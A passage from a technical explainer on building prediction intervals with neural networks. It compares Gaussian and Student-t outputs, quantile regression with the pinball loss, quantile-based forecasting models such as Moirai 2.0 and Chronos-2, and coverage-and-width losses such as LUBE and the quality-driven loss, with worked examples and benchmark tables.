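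Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, go further and question whether the problem is common in large networks. They compared training methods on molecules, face photographs and tables of data, and found similar accuracy when they let each network train until its predicted mean stopped improving. For example, the average error in predicting people's ages from photographs was 4.86 years with ordinary likelihood training and 4.88 with a constant variance. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, before the network had finished learning the mean.

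These findings may be compatible with the earlier failures. Seitzer and colleagues also saw better results with larger networks on their sine curve, and Jordahn and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit every training example. A small network, or one whose training stops early, could still get stuck.

Large networks have the opposite fault, producing intervals that are far too narrow for new data. Once a network fits its training examples with zero error, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance v is 1/(2v). This is always positive, so training keeps pushing the variance towards zero. Jordahn and colleagues found that the predicted variances often still ranked the inputs correctly by uncertainty, and that multiplying them all by one constant, estimated from held-out data, restored the right scale.

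They propose training the mean alone and then fitting the variance on held-out data, much as Nix and Weigend did in their second phase. On one molecular-energy task, 200 held-out examples were enough for this method to give better likelihoods than networks trained on both outputs together. Seitzer and colleagues' loss did better on Californian house prices. A poor Gaussian interval is not always evidence against the Gaussian shape, because the variance may be wrong.

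### Logarithms and other families

For the log-normal example, a forecaster can keep the mean-variance network and train it on ln Y instead of Y. The logarithm is Gaussian, so the network's interval for it is correct, and undoing the logarithm at both ends gives

[exp(m − 1.645√v), exp(m + 1.645√v)]

Coverage stays the same, because ln Y lies between two values exactly when Y lies between their exponentials. With m = 0 and v = 1, the interval runs from 0.19 to 5.18, which is the equal-tailed interval in the first table. The network still has only two outputs, but the interval is now lopsided and never goes below zero.

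The same two outputs can also be used to calculate the shortest interval, with a different formula, and intervals at any other level. A network trained to predict the bounds of a 90% interval would have to learn new bounds for a 99% interval. Taking the logarithm changes the point forecast, because exp(m) is the median of Y, not its mean. The mean of a log-normal is exp(m + v/2), which is 1.65 in this example.

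The network can also output the parameters of a different family of distributions. Nix and Weigend say that their method works with any single-peaked family that has adjustable parameters. A mixture of Gaussians, as in Bishop's networks, can have several peaks.

One alternative is the Student-t distribution, a symmetric, bell-shaped curve with an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, that controls how heavy its tails are. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, trained networks to output the distribution's centre, scale and degrees of freedom for each input. In a simulation where a tenth of the training points had extra noise, the 90% intervals averaged 5.20 wide, compared with 6.36 for a Gaussian network. Both covered 95% of the test outcomes. A network that learned the bounds as quantiles covered 90%, matching the target, with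 narrower intervals than either.

The differences were much larger on real data. Concrete strength ranges over about 80 units in the data, and the median interval width over 20 runs was 171 for the smallest Gaussian network and 35 for the smallest Student-t network. With the largest networks, the widths were 130 and 19, although no method consistently reached 90% coverage. For building energy use, the largest Student-t network had a median width of 5.9 and 88.3% coverage, compared with 5.6 and 84.7% for learned quantiles. The Gaussian network's median width was 15.6.

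Heavy tails cannot explain all of the Gaussian networks' excess width. If outcomes lie within a range R, their standard deviation is at most R/2, so a 90% Gaussian interval with the correct variance is at most 1.645R wide. That limit is 132 for the concrete data, well below the smallest network's width of 171. The network therefore predicted a larger variance than the outcomes could have, which suggests that training failed. On exam performance data for 10,000 students, the Gaussian intervals also shrank from an average width of 198 in the smallest network to 9 in the largest, with about 90% coverage at both sizes. The Student-t intervals were 6.7 to 11 wide at every network size. Pourkamali-Anaraki's results show that the Student-t network was easier to train without much tuning, but they do not isolate the benefit of its heavier tails.

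A Student-t interval is still symmetric, so it cannot represent skew. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, discuss networks that use the SHASH distribution, which has separate parameters for skew and tail weight. They point out that this distribution can extend below zero, which makes it a poor fit for rainfall. Taking the logarithm of rainfall does not solve the problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined on days without rain.

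Brettin and Zanna compared mean-variance networks with networks that output quantiles, and their results show how much the choice of distribution family depends on the outcome. Gaussian distributions described daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations fairly well, but the quantile network did much better for rainfall. On simulated data with mildly skewed noise, the mean-variance network was reasonable for most outcomes but poor in the tails.

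Kabir and colleagues' second premise is therefore right about Gaussian intervals for strongly skewed outcomes, but the problem is the Gaussian family, not parametric outputs in general. Choosing a suitable family can be difficult when the shape of the distribution changes with the input, as it does on the A20. Van Lint and colleagues' skew ratio, (T90 − T50) / (T50 − T10), reaches 10 or more there when jams form. For a log-normal, this ratio always equals T90/T50, so a ratio of 10 with a median of 5 minutes would require one drive in ten to take at least 50 minutes. The log-normal ratio also cannot fall below 1, whereas the ratio on the A20 does so in severe congestion. A parametric network for this road would need a family that can skew in either direction and whose skew can vary independently of its spread, while a network that learns the bounds does not require choosing a family.

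## Quantile outputs, with each bound learned separately

Each end of an equal-tailed interval is a quantile, and a network can learn a quantile directly if it trains on the right loss. For a 90% interval, one output learns the 5% quantile and another learns the 95% quantile, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a family of distributions. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced this method, quantile regression, for linear models in 1978, and the same loss works for neural networks.

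### The pinball loss

Write τ for the chosen level, such as 0.95, and q for the network's output. The pinball loss for an outcome Y is

τ(Y − q) if Y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − Y) if Y is below q

At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, which is lowest at the median. At τ = 0.95, an output one minute too low gives a loss of 0.95 and one a minute too high gives a loss of 0.05, so an under-prediction is penalized 19 times as much as an over-prediction of the same size. The bakery's losses equal four times the pinball loss for τ = 0.75.

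Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, show why the best output is the quantile. Write F(q) for the probability that the outcome falls at or below q. If q rises slightly, the loss grows at the rate 1 − τ for outcomes below q and shrinks at the rate τ for outcomes above it. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ[1 − F(q)] = F(q) − τ

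The slope is negative when F(q) < τ and positive when F(q) > τ, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. When τ = 0.95, this minimum is where 19 outcomes fall below q for every one above it.

Five drives of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 17 minutes show the calculation at the 70% level.

| Output q | Total cost of under-predictions | Total cost of over-predictions | Average loss |
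|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 17 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.7 |

The best output is 8 minutes, where the share of drives at or below q jumps from 60% to 80%. At the 30% level, the best output is 5 minutes. These two outputs give an interval from 5 to 8 minutes, which extends one minute below the median of 6 and two minutes above it.

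The slope depends only on how many drives fall on each side of q, not on how far they are from it. If the longest drive had taken 60 minutes instead of 17, both bounds would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise from 4.7 to 21.7 minutes, which would widen a Gaussian interval.

### Width and skew

The average loss over a data set averages the expected losses at the individual inputs. A network that can set q freely at each input therefore minimizes the average loss by outputting the right quantile at each one. For the quiet and noisy groups, this gives the fitted bands in the earlier table without a separate model of the variance or the size of the errors.

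The bounds can also lie at different distances from the median, because the loss for the upper bound does not include the lower bound. For the exponential delays, the median is 6.9 minutes and the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.5 to 30.0 minutes, so the interval extends 6.4 minutes below the median and 23.0 minutes above it.

Each bound has its own loss, but the two outputs usually share most of the network. In *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression*, Hong, Pandey and Aydin (2026) predict the strongest solar flare of the next 24 hours from images of the Sun's magnetic field. Their networks output a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. Each output has its own pinball loss, and training minimises the average of the three losses.

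### What the argument needs

The network must be flexible enough to vary its bounds with the input. If it could output only one pair of bounds for both the quiet and noisy groups, training would again produce the widened constant band, which misses too many of the noisy outcomes.

It also needs enough data near each input, especially for a bound in a long tail. With n independent outcomes at one input, the standard error of an estimated quantile is roughly

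√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the height of the probability density at the quantile. For 100 of the exponential delays, this gives an error of about 0.2 minutes for the 5% quantile and 4.4 minutes for the 95% quantile. A network rarely sees the same input 100 times, so it has to draw on similar inputs as well.

Estimating quantiles directly avoids assuming a distribution family, but it can require more data. If the outcomes are Gaussian, estimating the 95% quantile directly takes about 1.9 times as many outcomes as calculating it from the estimated mean and standard deviation with the same precision, so a mean-variance network may be the better choice.

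Past data can also be plentiful but no longer relevant. Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann (2024), in *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks*, trained several networks with the pinball loss on Dutch gas prices. The networks' intervals were generally too narrow during the price shock that began in summer 2022 and too wide afterwards. A simple network did better during the shock than an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences. Schlueter and colleagues suspect the data set was too small for the LSTM.

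The forecaster must choose the quantile levels before training. Even at those levels, the intervals can contain a smaller share of new observations than intended. Forecasters often correct this with held-out data.

### Crossing bounds

Because each quantile has its own loss, the output for a lower level may exceed the output for a higher one at some inputs, an error known as crossing. Crossing is unlikely between the two ends of a 90% interval, which lie 3.29 standard deviations apart in a Gaussian distribution. The 50% and 55% quantiles are only 0.13 standard deviations apart, so small errors can reverse them.

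*Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) mentions two remedies for quantile outputs that cross. One adds a penalty to the training loss when crossing occurs. The other builds the correct order into the network, for example by having it output the lowest quantile and then a series of positive gaps between successive quantiles.

A forecaster can also sort the outputs after training. Sorting never raises the total pinball loss, whatever the outcome. If the outputs are 9 for the 50% level and 8 for the 60% level, and the outcome is 10, the losses total 1.7. Swapping the outputs reduces the total to 1.6. But crossing often indicates that the network has learned the quantiles poorly in that region, and sorting does not fix that.

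### All levels in one network

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz avoid fixing the levels in advance by making the level τ an extra input to the network, a method they call simultaneous quantile regression. For each example at each training step, they draw a random level between 0 and 1 and apply the pinball loss at that level. After training, a forecaster can get a 90% interval by entering 0.05 and 0.95, or a 99% interval from the same network by entering 0.005 and 0.995. In a simulation with ten inputs, learning the levels jointly also greatly reduced crossing.

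"Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning" compares six methods on eight standard data sets, with a target of 95% coverage. Only simultaneous quantile regression and a network with Gaussian outputs came within 2.5 percentage points of the target on the validation data for all eight. The quantile intervals were narrower than the Gaussian ones on five data sets, wider on two and equally wide on one. The largest reduction was on Boston house prices, where the quantile intervals had an average width of 0.36, compared with 0.55 for the Gaussian ones, but they also covered less of the test data (92% compared with 94%). Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so these data sets provide only weak evidence against the Gaussian shape.

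### Quantiles on a different scale

If g is an increasing function, the τ quantile of g(Y) is g applied to the τ quantile of Y. An increasing function keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the same share of them stays below the transformed value. A decreasing function reverses the order, which swaps the 5% and 95% quantiles. Means do not generally carry over through transformations in this way.

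If the 90% equal-tailed interval for travel time on the 6.5-kilometre stretch of the A20 is 4 to 13 minutes, converting its endpoints to average speeds gives the 90% equal-tailed interval for speed, 30 to 97.5 kilometres an hour. Means do not convert this way. If half the drives take 4 minutes and half take 13, the mean time of 8.5 minutes corresponds to 46 kilometres an hour, but the mean speed is 64.

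The shortest interval on one scale doesn't convert to the shortest interval on another, either. For the log-normal outcome of the previous section, undoing the logarithm turns the shortest interval on the logarithmic scale into the equal-tailed interval on the original scale, which is much wider than the shortest interval there.

This property lets a forecaster train on whichever scale suits the network. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon forecasting network that has to handle series of very different sizes. The network subtracts each series' past mean, divides by its past standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine. This function is nearly linear close to zero and grows like a logarithm further out, so extreme values have less influence on training. Unlike the logarithm, it also accepts zero and negative values. The network learns quantiles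 on this scale, and reversing the steps gives quantiles on the original one.

The choice of scale does not change the ideal quantiles, but if a network cannot match them everywhere, the scale affects where it fits them best.

### The dispute over equal tails

Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) argue in *Relaxed Quantile Regression* that fixing the levels at α/2 and 1 − α/2 makes the interval needlessly wide when outcomes are skewed. This happens with the exponential delays. Learning every level and then searching for the narrowest pair would avoid the problem, but Pouplin and colleagues consider this a much harder learning task. The search could also favour pairs that look narrow only because the network has estimated them wrongly.

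Their alternative trains two outputs, a and b, without assigning either to a level. It applies the pinball loss to the product

κ = (Y − a)(Y − b)

which is negative when the outcome lies between a and b and positive when it lies outside. An outcome outside the interval costs (1 − α)κ, and an outcome inside costs α times the size of κ. At the 90% level, the two weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

To see which interval this selects, let w be 1 − α for outcomes outside the interval and −α for outcomes inside. The slopes of the expected loss are zero when

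E[w(Y − a)] = 0 and E[w(Y − b)] = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives E[w] = 0, which holds when the coverage is exactly 1 − α. Then E[wY] = 0, so the outcomes inside the interval must have the same mean as those outside. Neither condition favours a narrow interval. For the exponential delays, the solution runs from 0.8 to 39.3 minutes, which is wider than the equal-tailed interval.

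Pouplin and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared width and raise the target coverage slightly to offset the penalty's effect. They tested the method on simulated noise with a target coverage of 80%. All the methods gave the same width when the noise was symmetric. With skewed noise, coverage was almost the same across methods, but the average width was 1.61 for ordinary quantile regression, 1.72 for the new loss without the penalty and 1.50 with it.

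The advantage was smaller on twelve real data sets with a target of 90%.

| Method | Data sets with coverage within 2.5 points of the target | Data sets with the narrowest intervals, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed loss with width penalty | 12 | 9 |
| Ordinary quantile regression | 12 | 8 |
| All levels learned, equal tails | 9 | 0 |
| All levels learned, narrowest pair | 5 | 1 |

Searching for the narrowest pair harmed coverage, as expected. But ordinary quantile regression with equal tails did nearly as well as the relaxed loss. Pouplin and colleagues cite the skewed histograms of outcomes in these data sets as a sign that skewed noise is common. Those histograms pool all the inputs, however, and outcomes can be skewed overall even if the noise at each input is symmetric.

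The main argument for equal tails is that the user knows the risk on each side. A traveller who allows for a 30-minute delay, the upper end of the equal-tailed interval, will be late one time in twenty. One who allows for 23 minutes, the upper end of the shortest interval, will be late one time in ten. The user can't learn this from the label "90%", because the shortest interval can divide the remaining 10% between the two sides in any way, and differently at each input. Pouplin and colleagues accept that quantile regression is appropriate when a user requires centred intervals, but they doubt that requiring them is wise when outcomes are skewed.

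Unequal quantile levels are a compromise when the skew always has the same direction. For the exponential delays, training at the 1% and 91% levels would give an interval from 0.1 to 24.1 minutes. This is only 4% wider than the shortest interval, and the user still knows the risk on each side. On the A20, the skew reverses during the day, so no single pair of unequal levels would suit every hour.

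Which interval is better depends on its use. A traveller with a train to catch needs the upper quantile, and the lower one hardly matters. The shortest interval is better for someone who wants to narrow down the likely values and considers a miss equally bad on either side.

### Pre-trained forecasters

Many recent forecasting networks learn from large collections of time series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, and then forecast new series without further training. Their designers cannot know in advance what distribution a new series will have.

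The first version of Salesforce's Moirai addressed this with a mixture of four distributions. In *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined a Student-t for general use, a negative binomial for counts, a log-normal for right-skewed data and a narrow Gaussian for confident predictions. They reasoned that a symmetric distribution does not suit series that are always positive, and that no simple family would fit every data set.

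Moirai 2.0 instead outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and trains on the pinball loss. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) report in *Moirai 2.0* that the mixture was less effective in practice and made the model considerably more complicated to design and train. The pinball loss also matches how forecasting benchmarks score probabilistic forecasts. The new model is more accurate than the largest first version and thirty times smaller, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantile outputs, because Liu and colleagues also changed the architecture and the training data. They attribute most of the gains to the architecture and to the way the model feeds its quantiles forward.

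Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronos-2* that quantiles avoid imposing a strict parametric form, such as a normal distribution, and that the extreme levels help to cover rare events. The model's outermost quantiles give a 98% interval, whereas Moirai 2.0's give only an 80% interval.

Google's TimesFM has also moved to quantile outputs. Woo and colleagues listed the original model as making only point forecasts, but *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which tests version 2.5, classes TimesFM among the models that output quantiles directly. Toto 1.0 instead outputs a mixture of Student-t distributions, and Sundial generates sample forecasts from which the user calculates quantiles.

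Quantile outputs describe each future step separately and do not show how one step depends on the last. A model that makes long forecasts by feeding its outputs back in as inputs therefore needs a rule for which values to feed back. Using only the median discards the uncertainty. Moirai 2.0 continues the forecast from each of its nine quantiles, which gives 81 values for the next step, and then reduces these to nine quantiles again.

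### Coverage in independent tests

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pre-trained models with quantile outputs on six data sets. They measured the gap between each stated level and the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile. Averaged over the nine levels from 10% to 90%, the gap was usually about 5 percentage points or less, though it was much larger for monthly patent counts. When models made long forecasts by feeding their outputs back in as inputs, their intervals were consistently too narrow.

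Adler and colleagues also isolated the effect of the output type by keeping the body of each pre-trained model and training new output layers that predicted quantiles, a Gaussian, a Student-t or a mixture of four distribution families. Quantiles, the Student-t and the mixture had very similar calibration errors. The Gaussian was clearly worse, with intervals that were too wide, like the 50% Gaussian interval in the log-normal example.

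*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reaches a similar conclusion with 14 models and 55 data sets. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for some of the models. The first column of results pools all future steps, and the second measures each step separately. The third also compares outcomes with the value of the predicted quantile, so that errors at high and low predictions cannot cancel out.

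| Model | Output | All steps pooled | Each step separately | By predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Moirai, large | Mixture | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Sundial | Samples | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The first Moirai, which predicts a mixture distribution, was at least as well calibrated as most of the quantile models, so the move to quantiles has probably improved simplicity and accuracy more than coverage. The test did not include Moirai 2.0. Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

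Ansari and colleagues report better results for Chronos-2 in their own tests of 90%, 95% and 98% intervals. It came first in 23 of 24 comparisons of coverage error and of a score that combines coverage with width. These results are compatible with the independent test, because that test used quantile levels from 10% to 90%, while Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 only with models that can produce the more extreme quantiles these intervals need. But good average results do not guarantee coverage on a particular series. On daily traffic data from Seattle, the 90% intervals from Chronos-2 contained only 77% of later outcomes.

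Estimation noise causes part of the increase in the last column, but much of the rest reflects real differences between high and low predictions. When the small version of the first Moirai predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, although its average calibration on that data set looked good. Errors of this kind were statistically significant on 73% to 82% of data sets for the first Moirai models and on 45% to 69% for the quantile models.

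## Training both bounds at once for coverage and width

Quantile regression fixes the probability of an outcome falling beyond each bound, and this determines the interval's width. Direct interval training instead trains both bounds with a single loss based on the interval's coverage and width, so the split of misses between the two sides is learned. At a single input, an ideal loss of this kind would give the shortest interval with the required coverage. For the exponential delays, that interval is 0 to 23.0 minutes, compared with 0.5 to 30.0 minutes for the equal-tailed interval. The difficulty is finding a loss that has its minimum at the shortest interval and that a computer can minimise.

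### Width times a penalty

Khosravi and colleagues introduced the earliest such method in 2011 and called it lower upper bound estimation, or LUBE. Its loss is the coverage width-based criterion:

CWC = PINAW × [1 + γ exp(η(1 − α − PICP))]

PINAW is the mean width divided by the range of the outcomes. The switch γ is 1 when the measured coverage, PICP, is below the nominal level and 0 otherwise, and η, usually 50, sets how steeply the penalty rises. Suppose the nominal level is 90% and there are 100 outcomes. If the intervals cover 90 of them, the criterion equals PINAW. If they cover 89, it is 2.65 times PINAW, so missing one more outcome lowers the criterion only if the mean width falls by more than 62%.

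Because the penalty multiplies the width, intervals of zero width score zero, which is better than any useful interval can score. Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally produced this solution, and Kabir and colleagues call it frequent. At zero coverage the penalty factor is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so the score is low only if the two bounds coincide almost exactly. But if the software lets the bounds cross, the width becomes negative, and the same factor makes the score strongly negative.

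A later version of the criterion adds the penalty to the width:

CWC = PINAW + γ exp(η(1 − α − PICP))

Zero-width intervals now receive the full penalty. But the penalty still jumps from 0 to 1 as coverage drops below the target, and a jump of 1 is as large as the entire range of the outcomes. Another revision subtracts 1 from the exponential, so the penalty starts at zero and grows smoothly as coverage falls further.

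All three versions depend on a count of covered outcomes, and Khosravi and colleagues believed that this ruled out gradient descent. For years, researchers trained these networks with methods that only compare values of the loss, such as simulated annealing, which changes the weights at random and mostly keeps the changes that help.

### A penalty derived from the binomial distribution

Pearce and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by a statistical argument. If each of n intervals covers its outcome independently with probability 1−α, the number covered follows a binomial distribution. For large n this is close to a Gaussian with mean n(1−α) and variance nα(1−α). Taking the negative logarithm of its height at the observed count, and dropping constants, gives

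n / [α(1 − α)] × (1 − α − PICP)²

This is the shortfall in coverage, measured in standard errors and then squared. With a 95% target and 100 outcomes, 93% coverage gives a value of 0.84. With 1,000 outcomes, the same shortfall gives 8.4, which is stronger evidence of a fault.

The quality-driven loss applies this penalty only when coverage is too low:

loss = mean width of the intervals that cover their outcome + λ × n / [α(1 − α)] × max(0, 1 − α − PICP)²

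The weight λ sets how much coverage matters relative to width. Pearce and colleagues leave the widths of intervals that miss out of the loss, because shrinking those intervals further would lower the loss while moving the bounds away from the outcome. Pouplin and colleagues object that it is a strong assumption to treat misses as independent and their count as Gaussian, and that it is unclear whether the loss guarantees coverage. Because the penalty depends on the coverage of a whole batch, the network can offset misses at one input with extra coverage at another.

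### Why plain gradients fail

An example with ten data points shows what goes wrong when gradient descent uses exact counts. All ten points have the same input, and their outcomes are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0. The lower bound is fixed at 0.15, the target coverage is 80%, and training adjusts only the upper bound. The best upper bound is 0.9, because the interval then covers exactly eight outcomes. With λ = 15, the loss is as follows.

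| Upper bound | Outcomes covered | Width | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | jump |
| 0.89 | 7 | 0.74 | 10.1 | +1 |
| 0.79 | 6 | 0.64 | 38.1 | +1 |

Moving the bound between two neighbouring outcomes changes the width but not the count. The slope is therefore +1 almost everywhere, so gradient descent keeps lowering the bound. The jump at 0.9 doesn't stop it, because a slope measures change only very close to a point.

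Pearce and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation. An outcome Y contributes

σ(s(Y − L)) × σ(s(U − Y))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s sets how sharply it rises. With their value of s = 160, an outcome 0.01 inside the upper bound counts as 0.83 and one 0.01 outside it as 0.17. When the bound approaches an outcome from above, the count begins to fall, and the penalty pushes the bound back.

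When a bound moves slightly, an outcome 0.1 beyond it changes the approximate count less than a millionth as much as an outcome exactly on it. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, only those very close to a bound noticeably affect how the count changes, which may be one reason this loss is difficult to train.

### Ten data sets against Gaussian ensembles

Pearce and colleagues compared the quality-driven loss with mean-variance networks on ten standard data sets, with a coverage target of 95%. Both methods used ensembles of five networks to account for model uncertainty.

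| Data set | Coverage, Gaussian | Coverage, direct | Width, Gaussian | Width, direct | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 89% | 92% | 0.87 | 1.16 | +33% |
| Concrete strength | 92% | 94% | 1.00 | 1.09 | +9% |
| Building energy | 99% | 97% | 0.50 | 0.47 | −7% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 97% | 96% | 1.14 | 1.25 | +10% |
| Naval propulsion | 99% | 98% | 0.31 | 0.28 | −10% |
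| Power plant | 96% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.86 | −6% |
| Protein structure | 96% | 95% | 2.69 | 2.27 | −15% |
| Wine quality | 90% | 92% | 2.50 | 2.33 | −7% |
| Yacht | 98% | 96% | 0.30 | 0.17 | −43% |
| Song release year | 96% | 96% | 2.91 | 2.48 | −15% |

Pearce and colleagues report an average reduction in width of 11.6%, which leaves out Boston and concrete, where the direct intervals were wider but also covered more. Including those two would lower the average to about 5%. Leaving out yacht as well as those two would lower it to about 7% over the remaining seven datasets. Both methods had less than 95% coverage on Boston, concrete and wine.

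Some of the narrowing comes from removing excess coverage. On building energy, the direct intervals were 7% narrower and covered 97% instead of 99%, but lowering a Gaussian interval's coverage from 99% to 97% would narrow it by 16% without changing its shape. The song data are better evidence because the direct intervals were 15% narrower at the same coverage, though this result is from a single run.

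Pearce and colleagues suspect that the simulated kin8nm data have Gaussian noise, which would explain why the Gaussian ensemble did better there. They also tried to test whether the direct method gained more where the errors were less Gaussian, but the normality tests were too unreliable to tell. The experiment therefore shows a modest average gain but does not establish that skew caused it.

Training was fragile. The direct method needed a lower learning rate and two to ten times as many passes through the data, and λ ranged from 4 to 40 across the data sets. When Pouplin and colleagues tested the quality-driven loss on twelve data sets with a 90% target, its coverage came within 2.5 points of the target on eleven, but its intervals were never the narrowest. *Tube Loss* (Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra, 2026) gives benchmark results for the same setup, in which the quality-driven loss averaged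 62% coverage on the power-plant data. The standard error was 14 points, which is large enough to suggest that some runs failed outright.

In Pearce and colleagues' simulations, the older LUBE loss, softened in the same way as theirs, did about as well. They had not expected a large change in performance, since their improvements were mainly to the theory and ease of use.

### Later repairs

*Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation* (Morales and Sheppard, 2022) describes a successor called QD+, which adds a point forecast and penalises the network when that forecast lies outside the interval. Morales and Sheppard's own method trains one network for the point forecast and another for the bounds, and automatically adjusts the balance between width and coverage during training. On eight benchmark data sets, its intervals were narrower than those of three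 earlier methods and kept the nominal coverage.

QD+ does not always train reliably. Anand and colleagues used it to train forecasting networks on six time series with a coverage target of 95%, but the intervals covered only 43% of values for sunspots and 79% for temperatures.

Su, Ting and Ansel (2018), in *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, avoid the coverage penalty altogether. For each example in a batch, they calculate how much the interval would have to grow or shrink around its midpoint to just reach the outcome:

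k = |U + L − 2Y| / (U − L)

If the interval is 10 to 20 and the outcome is 24, the interval must be scaled about its midpoint by a factor k of 1.8 to reach the outcome, which gives 6 to 24. For a 90% target, the 90th percentile of these factors is the scale at which the batch has exactly 90% coverage. The loss is that scale times the total width of the intervals. In practice, Su and colleagues average several factors near the percentile so that more than one example affects the slope of the loss.

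Halving every interval's width doubles the scale and leaves the loss unchanged, so the network cannot lower the loss by collapsing the intervals. It has to improve their positions and relative widths. The method still needs large batches, and Su and colleagues start training with a simpler loss to prevent early divergence.

They tested it on song release years and on sale prices of internet domain names, which have a mean of $1,971 and a median of $1,000. After training, they rescaled every method's intervals to exactly 90% coverage.

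| Method | Mean width, domain prices | Mean width, release years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for mean and variance | $3,689 | 27.4 |
| Gaussian ensemble | $3,437 | 25.7 |
| Quantiles, best fixed pair of levels | $3,485 | 22.5 |
| Scaled bounds | $2,756 | 21.3 |

For domain prices, the scaled bounds were 21% narrower than quantile intervals, even though Su and colleagues had searched for the best pair of quantile levels. The quantile intervals had to use the same pair for every domain name, while scaled bounds can fall at different quantiles for different names. Overall coverage was equal, but coverage may have differed between kinds of domain, so differences in skew may not explain the entire reduction in width.

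The bounds also depend closely on the coverage level used in training. When Su and colleagues rescaled the 90% network's intervals to 70% coverage, the mean width was $2,183, compared with $1,185 for a network trained at 70%.

Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri (2024), in *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation*, question whether training should minimise mean width. Power companies hold reserve capacity to cover the worst case, so a few very wide intervals can be expensive even if the mean width is low. The paper's loss function therefore penalises the widest intervals more heavily.

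### Wind power and electricity demand

A loss that considers only width and coverage treats a near miss and a distant one alike. Kabir and colleagues point out that a network can then ignore sudden rises and falls, which are the events that a grid operator most needs to anticipate. Their cost function adds a term for the distance of the misses:

cost = PINAW + ρ × PINAFD + β(1 − α + δ − PICP)²

PINAFD is the average distance from a missed outcome to the nearer bound, divided by the range of the outcomes. Kabir and colleagues set ρ to 1 and β to 1,000. The margin δ = α/50 raises the coverage target slightly, because coverage often drops a little on new data. Their penalty, unlike the quality-driven one, also applies when coverage is too high, so it guides the search toward the target from both sides.

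They trained small networks with simulated annealing to predict British wind generation and electricity demand five minutes ahead from the four latest measurements and the time of day. The table shows the results for 95% wind intervals. Widths and misses are percentages of the outcomes' range, and the spread is the standard deviation of coverage across trained networks, in percentage points.

| Loss | Width | Coverage | Spread of coverage | Average miss | Runs that converged |
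|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE | 5.42 | 95.14% | 1.42 | 1.23 | about 92% |
| Width plus a charge for the distance of misses (Wan) | 7.74 | 95.11% | 0.33 | 0.41 | about 99% |
| Width plus distance from the midpoint (Marín) | 9.02 | 95.21% | 1.42 | 1.09 | 99.2% |
| Width plus misses, when coverage is low (Zhang) | 5.23 | 94.15% | 3.42 | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Kabir and colleagues | 7.40 | 95.09% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 99.8% |

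Kabir and colleagues' loss gave much steadier coverage than LUBE, and the values that fell outside its intervals were less than half as far from them. But its intervals were 37% wider for wind and 13% wider for demand. The loss's weight on coverage helps to explain the extra width. In the units of the table, a deviation of 0.1 percentage points from the coverage target adds as much to the loss as 10 points of width, which is more than the width of the whole interval.

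They say that their method gives a much lower sum of width and average miss, but their results are mixed. Their method has a lower sum than LUBE at 80% and 90%, but LUBE's is lower at 95% for both wind and demand. Zhang's loss has a lower sum than theirs in five of the six comparisons, although its coverage varies far more between networks. The LUBE averages leave out failed runs and intervals that were clearly too wide or too narrow, so a forecaster who trains a single LUBE network could do considerably worse than these averages.

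Because all five methods learn the bounds directly, the experiment helps in choosing between these losses but does not test Kabir and colleagues' broader premise that learned bounds fit skewed outcomes better than Gaussian intervals do.

### Relaxed quantile regression, one outcome at a time

Pouplin and colleagues' relaxed loss depends on the product (Y − a)(Y − b) for a single example and doesn't require counting covered outcomes, so gradient descent can use it without sigmoids. The last section showed that this loss gives the right coverage and makes the mean outcome inside the interval equal to the mean outside, and the individual training steps show why.

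W is the current width and m is the midpoint. For one outcome, the slopes of the loss with respect to a and b give the following changes, before multiplying by the step size.

| Outcome | Change in width | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|
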